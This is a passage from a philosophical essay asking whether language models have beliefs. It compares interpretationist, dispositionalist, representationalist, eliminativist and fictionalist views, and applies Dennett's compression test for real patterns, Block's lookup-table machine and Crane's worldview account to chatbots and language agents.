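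Chalmers considers several existing methods and finds that none yet provides such a log. A probe can track only propositions that a researcher has thought of in advance. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into simpler features without being told what to look for, tend to find concepts rather than whole propositions. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge does not reveal what the system believes about the bridge. A model's written reasoning contains whole sentences, but they may not match the process that produced its answer.

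The Jacobian lens has the same difficulty with propositions. Suppose it showed "Nadia", "car" and "drive" while a model was reading about Tom. The model might believe that Nadia's car is in the drive, or that it isn't. It might only be considering the possibility, or tracking what Tom thinks. To write one line of the log, a theorist would need to know how the model combines these concepts, and what makes the result a belief rather than a supposition or a wish.

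## Judging whether the attributed beliefs are real

Even if researchers built a complete thought log, philosophers could still disagree about whether its entries were beliefs. They disagree in the same way about people. Suppose Ella hurries to a café at ten to five, and a theorist explains this by saying she believes it closes at five. The theorist can also predict that she will be surprised to see people ordering food there at half past five. The word "belief" may name a state of Ella, or it may only be a convenient way of talking about what she does.

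*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) compares beliefs to centres of gravity. A centre of gravity is a mathematical point, so nobody can find one by cutting an object open, but engineers need it to design things that don't fall over. Two of Dennett's critics disagreed about whether centres of gravity are real or useful fictions, and each thought the answer obvious. Dennett contrasts them with his "lost sock centre", the centre of the smallest sphere that would contain every sock he has ever lost. Its definition is just as precise, but nobody has any use for it. If centres of gravity have a better claim to be real, it is because they help us describe real forces.

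### The main positions

Quine accepted that we need to talk about beliefs in everyday life, but he left them out of his strict description of the world, which covers only the physical makeup and behaviour of organisms. He based this on an argument about translation. Two translators could write manuals that fit everything the speakers of a language say and do, yet translate some sentences differently, and Quine thought no further fact would make one manual right. When we say that Ella believes the café closes at five, we use our own sentence to report her state of mind, so the same problem affects the report.

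Davidson accepted Quine's point about translation but thought it harmless. Water freezes at 32 degrees Fahrenheit and 0 degrees Celsius, but this doesn't make temperature unreal. Similarly, different sentences of ours might capture Ella's beliefs equally well, and those beliefs could still be real. Davidson was an interpretationist. According to *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025), he held that a fully informed interpreter could learn everything there is to know about what a speaker believes.

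Dispositionalists define belief without reference to an interpreter. According to the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy your desires if that belief and your other beliefs were true. Ella, for example, is disposed to hurry, to warn a friend who is running late, and to plan on eating elsewhere after five. Narrow dispositionalists count only what a system tends to do and how its mental states affect one another. Wide dispositionalists, such as Schwitzgebel, also count conscious feelings, like Ella's surprise. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini treat narrow dispositionalism and interpretationism as closely related because neither requires the believer to have any particular internal structure.

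The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that believing the café closes at five requires Ella to have a sentence-like representation in her brain with that meaning, and that this representation helps cause her to hurry. His theory offers an explanation of how a physical brain can reason. A computer can manipulate symbols by their shapes in ways that fit their meanings. It can get from "if A, then B" and "A" to "B" without anything inside it understanding the symbols. If thoughts are symbols of this kind, the same process could explain how one belief leads to another that follows from it.

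Paul Churchland agreed with Fodor that belief talk is a theory about what goes on inside us, but expected neuroscience to replace it. He argued that the theory has hardly changed since ancient Greece and explains little about sleep, mental illness or how we learn. On this view, called eliminativism, beliefs may turn out not to exist, just as witches did. Churchland still admired the theory's predictive power. Dennett calls Churchland's forecast a hunch, because an account of Ella's neurons might predict her behaviour better but be far too laborious to use. But that shows only that people would keep talking about beliefs, which Churchland could accept, since we still talk about sunrise.

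Fictionalists also continue to talk about beliefs without accepting that people have inner ones. In *Mind as Metaphor* (2023), Adam Toon argues that we pretend people have an inner world of representations, much as if they carried notes in their heads, and that this pretence helps us describe how they really behave. Krzysztof Poslajko's *Unreal Beliefs* (2024) defends a different anti-realism, in which beliefs exist, because many attributions are true in an undemanding sense, but are not real in the way scientific kinds are. Toon and Dennett could agree about everything Ella does and everything in her brain, and still disagree about whether "Ella believes the café closes at five" implies that there is something like a note in her head.

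### Dennett's test for a real pattern

Dennett holds that a pattern in some data is real if the data has a description shorter than a list of every item, whether or not anyone can find that description. His example is a picture made of 900 dots in ten rows. Each row alternates between ten black dots and ten white ones, starting with black, which makes five black bars. He then has a computer change some dots at random.

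Listing the colour of every dot takes 900 bits, or one bit per dot. Someone who already knows about the bars needs to be told only which dots are wrong. If each dot has an independent probability *p* of being wrong, the shortest possible message uses on average

*H(p)* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

bits per dot.

| Dots changed | Bits per dot | Bits for 900 dots |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.08 | 73 |
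| 10% | 0.47 | 422 |
| 25% | 0.81 | 730 |
| 33% | 0.91 | 823 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 900 |

These savings require an efficient code. Stating a dot's position among 900 takes about ten bits, so listing the 90 errors expected at 10% noise individually would take about 900 bits and save nothing. The message must also describe the bars. If that takes 50 bits, the message for the picture with 33% noise is still slightly shorter than the full list, but the message for the picture with 50% noise is longer. By Dennett's test, the bars are no longer present in the picture with 50% noise, even though the same program produced it.

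Geometry Matters reproduces six checkerboard images by the philosopher Tyler Millhouse, each noisier than the last. Every file is 65 KB before compression. Afterwards, the sizes are 1, 19, 30, 46, 58 and 65 KB, so the strength of a pattern is a matter of degree.

The same calculation applies to Colin, the accounts clerk. The theorist's first characterisation, that he sends every invoice over £500 for approval, got 12 of his next 40 invoices wrong. Correcting those errors takes about 35 bits, compared with 40 for listing what he did. The revised characterisation, which makes an exception for standing orders, got two wrong, and correcting it takes about 11 bits. If the record already shows which invoices are standing orders, the exception shortens the total description as long as it takes fewer than about 24 bits to state. That is roughly five letters of plain text, so 40 invoices are too few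 to justify the exception by compression alone. Over 400 invoices with the same error rates, the saving would be about 240 bits, enough to state a whole clause.

One of Dennett's examples is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that a computer switches on or off according to one rule. A cell stays as it is if exactly two of its eight neighbours are on, comes on if exactly three are, and otherwise goes off. In principle, someone could arrange the cells to work as a computer playing chess. Anyone could predict its behaviour perfectly by applying the rule to trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps, but someone who realised it was playing chess could predict much of what it would do by working out the best move. That prediction is riskier, since the program may play badly or stray cells may break the machine, but it takes far less work. Predicting that Ella will duck a thrown brick,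 by considering what she believes and wants, saves just as much work.

This answers the suspicion that belief talk only seems to work because its users encourage one another. Astrologers also have an elaborate system of patterns, but Dennett points out that people have got rich only by selling those patterns to others, not by betting on them.

A real pattern need not come from an orderly process. Fodor thinks the regularity in Ella's behaviour is the blurred effect of an orderly process in her brain, as the bars are the blurred effect of an orderly program. Dennett shows that a different process can produce nearly the same picture. He started with a soft scatter of dots, denser in five places, then repeatedly took a window of three dots and gave them all the majority colour. Sharp-looking edges appeared, although the original scatter had none. He and Churchland suspect that the sharp edges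 of beliefs appear in a similar way, when people put vaguer and more complicated states into words.

One weakness of the test is that a description's length depends partly on the language it is in, the problem Armstrong and Mindermann met when they tried to use simplicity to infer preferences. The same data can also have many compressible patterns, and a theorist who counts them all as real may end up with too many. The philosopher Pascal Engel objects that Dennett's notion of a pattern is too indeterminate to satisfy realists, because Dennett does not work out systematically how patterns of belief relate to the physical facts. Passing the test also doesn't make a pattern a belief, since the tides are highly compressible but have no beliefs. For Dennett, Ella's pattern differs because its short description treats her as rational.

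### When two interpreters disagree

Dennett imagines that Brown and Jones broadly agree about Ella's beliefs but differ on some details, and that each bets on what she will do. Suppose they bet on 100 of her choices. Both are right about 85 and both are wrong about five. Brown alone is right about another five, and Jones alone about the remaining five. Each is right 90% of the time, and there is no pattern in who wins when their bets differ.

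Brown and Jones each treat their own failures to predict Ella's behaviour as noise. Dennett thinks this could continue indefinitely, even if they disagreed about something as serious as whether she would take her own life. If Brown predicted that correctly, it would not prove his characterisation better overall, any more than correctly predicting that she would order lobster would prove Jones's better. Dennett thinks both patterns are real, and that no deeper fact makes one of them Ella's real beliefs.

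He still thinks some characterisations are better than others. A theorist who can explain Ella's behaviour only by saying that a passing fantasy made her mistake the bullets for chocolates in foil is probably wrong. Brown and Jones, however, both make good predictions without such strained explanations.

Davidson's comparison with temperature scales does not fit this case. A reading of 32°F does not conflict with a reading of 0°C, but Brown and Jones make incompatible bets. If Brown says that Ella believes the café closes at five and Jones says she does not, they can't both be right without some qualification.

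One possible qualification is that beliefs are relative to whoever attributes them. Curry (2018), in *How Beliefs Are Like Colors*, holds that to have a belief is to live in a pattern that an actual attributor identifies with taking the world to be some way. He distinguishes beliefs in this everyday sense from the internal states that some cognitive scientists call beliefs. On such a view, Ella might have a belief relative to Brown but not to Jones.

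The alternative is to say that Ella definitely has the beliefs on which the two characterisations agree, and that there is no fact about the rest. The numbers give this some support. A third theorist who knew both characterisations would find that their shared predictions were right 94% of the time, and would treat the ten disputed choices as coin tosses. Correcting either characterisation alone takes about 47 bits over the 100 choices, while correcting the combination takes about 38. The nine bits saved are far fewer than the number needed to state a second characterisation. Over 10,000 choices the saving would be about 900 bits, which might be enough if the two overlapped heavily. In that case, the best description would leave the disputed beliefs open.

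Fodor would expect to find a representation in Ella's head that agreed with either Brown's or Jones's account of her beliefs. That would break the tie Dennett describes between the two accounts, but whether such a representation exists is an empirical question. Quine compared people who share a language to bushes trimmed into identical elephant shapes, with different twigs and branches underneath. Ella's head might similarly contain plenty of structure, but none that favours Brown's account or Jones's.

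### Block's machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that seems to refute interpretationism. Its programmers have stored every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything said so far and prints the next line. It could discuss the café's closing time as well as Ella can, and a theorist would predict its replies best by attributing beliefs to it. Block thought it was no more intelligent than a toaster, and that any intelligence in its answers belonged to its programmers.

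The machine could not exist. If a person could choose among 1,000 remarks at each of 30 turns, the machine would need to store 10⁹⁰ replies to the thirtieth remark alone, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Any machine that could hold such a conversation would need a more compact way of producing its answers, much as Evans's speaker does with 20 words instead of 100 sentences. So if a real system talks sensibly for an hour, that is still good evidence that it isn't a table of replies.

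This argument defends interpretability as a sign of belief, but not as a definition of it. If having beliefs *is* being interpretable in this way, Block's machine would have beliefs if it existed, and its physical impossibility is irrelevant. An interpretationist can accept that result. We may be convinced that the machine believes nothing because we compare it with familiar tables, such as bus timetables, which do far less than it would.

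Most people will prefer to add a condition. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini report the philosopher William Child's distinction between pure interpretationism, which counts interpretability as enough for belief, and supplemented interpretationism, which counts it as enough only if certain background conditions hold. One such condition could be Davies's requirement of a common cause. Deleting one stored line from Block's machine would make it fail at one point in one conversation, whereas a person who forgot when the café closed would make mistakes in many. This condition excludes Block's machine without requiring sentences in the head. But an interpretationist who adopts it has to give up the claim that facts about behaviour alone determine what a system believes.

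McGregor and colleagues raise a different problem by proving that every system has some interpretation on which it is perfectly rational. If having such an interpretation were enough for belief, stones would have beliefs. Dennett can reply, as he did about the lectern, that an interpretation which only copies the system's behaviour into an imagined environment does not make prediction any easier.

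That excludes the tailor-made interpretations, but not Armstrong and Mindermann's sign reversals, such as the claim that Ella wants to go hungry and plans as badly as possible. Dennett can exclude these because the intentional stance treats the system as rational, and someone who reliably defeats her own aims isn't rational. The rationality requirement is then part of what he means by belief rather than something drawn from the data, and a critic may reasonably ask why reality should conform to it.

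List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, worries that Dennett's definition makes agency depend largely on the observer. He asks instead whether we have good explanatory reasons to view a system as an agent. A theorist who treats successful interpretation as evidence of belief can admit that it is sometimes misleading, as with Block's machine, but must then explain what the belief itself consists in.

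### Beliefs that nobody stored

Representationalists have such an account, but many of the beliefs in a characterisation do not fit it easily. Nobody stored the belief about zebras and overcoats, so representationalists have to say that the brain derives it from beliefs it does store.

Crane (2017), in *The Unity of Unconsciousness*, asks how many beliefs a person has. If each belief is a separate state with its own content, there should be an answer, even if nobody could find it, but a figure such as 1,758,876 seems absurd. Defenders of this view can reply that only stored beliefs need counting, but Crane thinks nobody has found even a rough test for which beliefs are stored. How easily a belief comes to mind is no guide. Anyone will agree at once that some houses are bigger than others, yet it is hard to believe that this is one of the brain's basic stored beliefs.

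A representationalist could answer that we often have no way to count things that really are separate, and that neuroscience may eventually provide a test. Crane replies that psychologists would first need a workable idea of what to look for. The obvious candidate is a sentence in a language of thought, and he says that forty years of research have found nothing like one.

Dennett's best-known example is harder for the store-and-derive reply to explain. A programmer says of a rival's chess program that it thinks it should get its queen out early. The remark is accurate and helps opponents beat the program. But no line of the program encodes this belief, and the program cannot derive it from what is encoded. The tendency is a by-product of many other rules. An interpretationist would say the program has the belief, while a strict representationalist would deny it.

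Fodor answered by separating the rules a system follows from the contents it reasons about. The rules may be built in without being represented anywhere, but a thought the system uses as a premise must be represented. On this view, the chess program represents where its queen is but has no belief about when to move it. The answer is consistent, and it matches Evans's distinction between the rat and the man, because the program can use its tendency only to move the queen. It implies that what a theorist attributes to a system may predict its behaviour well without being a belief.

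Finding a stored sentence would not always settle whether a belief is real either. Dennett describes Sam, an art critic who promotes his son's mediocre paintings. Sam may think they are good, or he may be pretending out of loyalty. Even if a scientist could read Sam's brain and found that his last judgement was that he had fathered a great artist, Sam might still have been deceiving himself.

### Crane's worldview

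These problems lead Crane to a more radical conclusion, that the unconscious mind does not consist of separate beliefs. On his view, a person has a "worldview", her whole attitude to how things are, which takes the form of a network of dispositions. When we say that she believes something, we use a proposition to model part of this network. A model simplifies to bring out one feature. For example, Ernest Rutherford compared the atom to the solar system to show how electrons are arranged around a nucleus, without implying that atoms contain planets.

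Crane describes three people on Westminster Bridge who all believe that the building in front of them is the British Parliament. Alice is an expert on the constitution. Bert, who grew up in the United States, uses "British" to mean "English". Carol does not distinguish Parliament from the government. They would draw very different conclusions from this belief. If the belief were one kind of inner state, defined by its content, it would be hard to explain how all three could be in it. The three attributions are equally good as models, because each identifies the building and one way the person represents it.

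The same account covers animals. Crane accepts as literally true that a dog barking under a tree believes the cat went up it, although the dog has no idea that trees are living things. A psychologist with another purpose could describe the same part of the dog's worldview in different words.

It also allows for a person's beliefs to be muddled. Crane extends Sam's story by supposing that a prize committee asks him to nominate the ten best young artists in complete secrecy, and that he leaves out his son. Perhaps he doesn't think his son is a great artist, or perhaps he does but has scruples about helping him in secret. Crane thinks there may be no answer as to which is true, because there are too many psychological facts about Sam rather than too few. If Sam then decides what he thinks, his decision may make his later behaviour more consistent, but the definite belief he reports would be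 partly a product of the question.

On this view, a belief base is a finite model of a network that may contain no sentences, rather than a guess about which sentences the system has stored. Two different bases can therefore both be good, as two maps of a city can. But Crane is not an interpretationist about the mind in general. He thinks at least some conscious thoughts must have their content without anyone interpreting them, because interpreting is itself something that minds do.

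Crane and Farkas (2022), in *The Limits of the Doxastic*, go further and doubt that the unconscious mind divides into beliefs and desires. Philosophers often discuss Juliet, a professor who sincerely says that the races are equally intelligent but treats her students as if she thought otherwise. Many accounts credit her with a hidden racist belief, or with two conflicting beliefs. Crane and Farkas suggest that she may simply feel more at ease with white students. Her preference is unjust, but it need not involve any opinion about intelligence. If they are right, a theorist who separates a system's beliefs from its desires may be imposing that division on the system.

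Some beliefs seem to come and go separately, which is a difficulty for Crane. For example, a man may forget only Konstantin's name, or a speaker may show the pattern of loss that Evans described. Crane can reply that networks may have parts, and that he denies only that the parts correspond neatly to the propositions we use. Experiments could show how neatly they correspond, and the answer may differ between names and political opinions.

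### What the positions imply for language models

Much of the disagreement about whether language models believe anything repeats this older debate. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, start from the sceptical view that models are like photocopiers, which pass on what people have written without believing any of it. They show that this view can explain even some sentences that no person has written. If a program took a sentence about Shakespeare's birth and replaced his name with Barack Obama's, the result would be new and false, but its words and grammar would still get their meaning from human writers.

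A model can invent a name for something new and keep using it for that thing. No earlier writer used the name in this way, so its reference cannot come from the training text. The simplest explanation is that the model has something like an intention to refer to the thing. If interpretationism is true, a system has beliefs and intentions when they explain its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that anyone who gives interpretationism some credence should treat these cases as evidence that models have beliefs.

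How strongly invented names support the claim that models have beliefs depends on one's credence in interpretationism. Suppose someone is 40% confident in it. She thinks that if it is true, invented names raise the probability that models have beliefs from 30% to 60%, and that if it is false, the probability stays at 10%. Her overall probability then rises from 18% to 30%. In *What Does ChatGPT Want?*, Goldstein and Lederman also use interpretationism as their guide to the attitudes of these systems.

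In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether models meet the conditions of several theories, including representationalism. One of their examples is a model that other researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or showing it a board. Researchers could use probes to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty from the model's activations, with an error rate of 1.7%. Changing those activations changed the moves the model chose. The model also played just as well after an opening that had been left out of its training. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models have internal representations of the world, though they mention evidence that some of the Othello model's success comes from a collection of rules of thumb.

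They are less sure about action. Nearly every theory of belief also requires stable dispositions to act, and a system could represent the world accurately but behave too haphazardly to have goals. They find the behaviour of models in games suggestive but not decisive. Smolin and Wilder's success in predicting decisions from a single number is also relevant, although a decision about an imaginary patient is a limited kind of action.

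Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever think this approach has the wrong starting point. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, Cappelen and Dever argue that models have beliefs and desires because they can answer questions and make suggestions. The argument is appealing because we ordinarily take answering a question to involve knowing, or at least believing, something. A sceptic will say that a recorded timetable service also answers questions, in a sense that requires no belief, and that we need an independent reason to think models answer them in a sense that does.

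The computer scientist Murray Shanahan recommends describing a chatbot as playing a role. In *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), he and his colleagues discuss a game of twenty questions in which the chatbot says it has thought of an object. If the user regenerates the reply that names the object, the chatbot may name a different one that also fits all its earlier answers. It had apparently not settled on either. A theorist who claimed that the chatbot believed all along that the object was a pear would have been wrong, even though the whole conversation fitted that claim. An interpretationist can accept this, because the regenerated replies are more behaviour to interpret. The result also depends on the system, since a model that writes private notes before it replies could record its choice at the start and keep to it.

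Shanahan has also argued that a model that only continues text lacks beliefs in the full sense, because it cannot check what it says against the world. This objection loses force as developers give models cameras, search tools and the ability to act. The philosopher Grace Helton's work suggests a related objection, that having a belief requires the ability to revise it in response to strong contrary evidence. A model's weights do not change while it talks to a user, so it may seem to lack this ability. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that models adapt to new information within a conversation. That seems enough if the believer is the conversation and not the weights.

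Two other sceptics, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that an output has a literal meaning only if the system has certain intentions, which language models cannot plausibly have. Lederman and Mahowald instead infer intentions from apparently meaningful outputs. Mallory's make-believe view of chatbots avoids choosing between these positions, and resembles Toon's attitude to talk about people's minds.

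Language agents, which are programs that give a language model a memory and a way to act, complicate the debate. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss a simulated town from 2023 in which each character keeps a file of observations, plans and goals in ordinary English. One character, whose goal was to hold a Valentine's Day party, invited the other residents, asked what they would like to do there, and used their answers in its plans. An interpretationist can hardly explain this without mentioning the party. A representationalist can open the file and read the sentences that guide the behaviour, which nobody has managed with a human brain. But most of what the character takes for granted, such as that guests need to know the date, is probably not in the file. It comes from the language model, which again raises the question of what is stored and what is derived.

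### Disagreements about evidence and about belief

A useful check is whether two people would still disagree if they knew everything the system would do and everything happening inside it.

| Question | Would they still disagree? |
|---|---|
| Do one set of beliefs and goals explain a model's answers and actions? | Probably not, once they agreed how good the fit must be |
| Does the model use an internal representation of a claim? | Probably not, once they agreed what counts as representing |
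| Will neuroscience predict people better than talk of beliefs does? | No, because the results would show it |
| Does the chess program believe it should get its queen out early? | Yes, because they already know how it works |
| Would Block's machine believe anything? | Yes, because Block has specified everything about it |
| Can a system with no conscious experience believe? | Yes, if one is a wide dispositionalist and the other a narrow one |

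The tie between Brown and Jones raises both kinds of question. The question about evidence is whether a longer record, or a look inside Ella, would break the tie. If neither did, the only remaining question would be whether one person can have two equally good sets of beliefs.

Disagreements of the second kind can still have practical consequences. On Schwitzgebel's view, a language agent without feelings is at most a borderline believer, while narrow dispositionalists would count it as a full one. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue from the narrower theories that some existing agents have desires, and that a being whose desires can be satisfied or frustrated may have a welfare that people ought to consider. Someone who rejects that argument because she has a stricter idea of belief and desire may agree with everything they say about how the agents behave.
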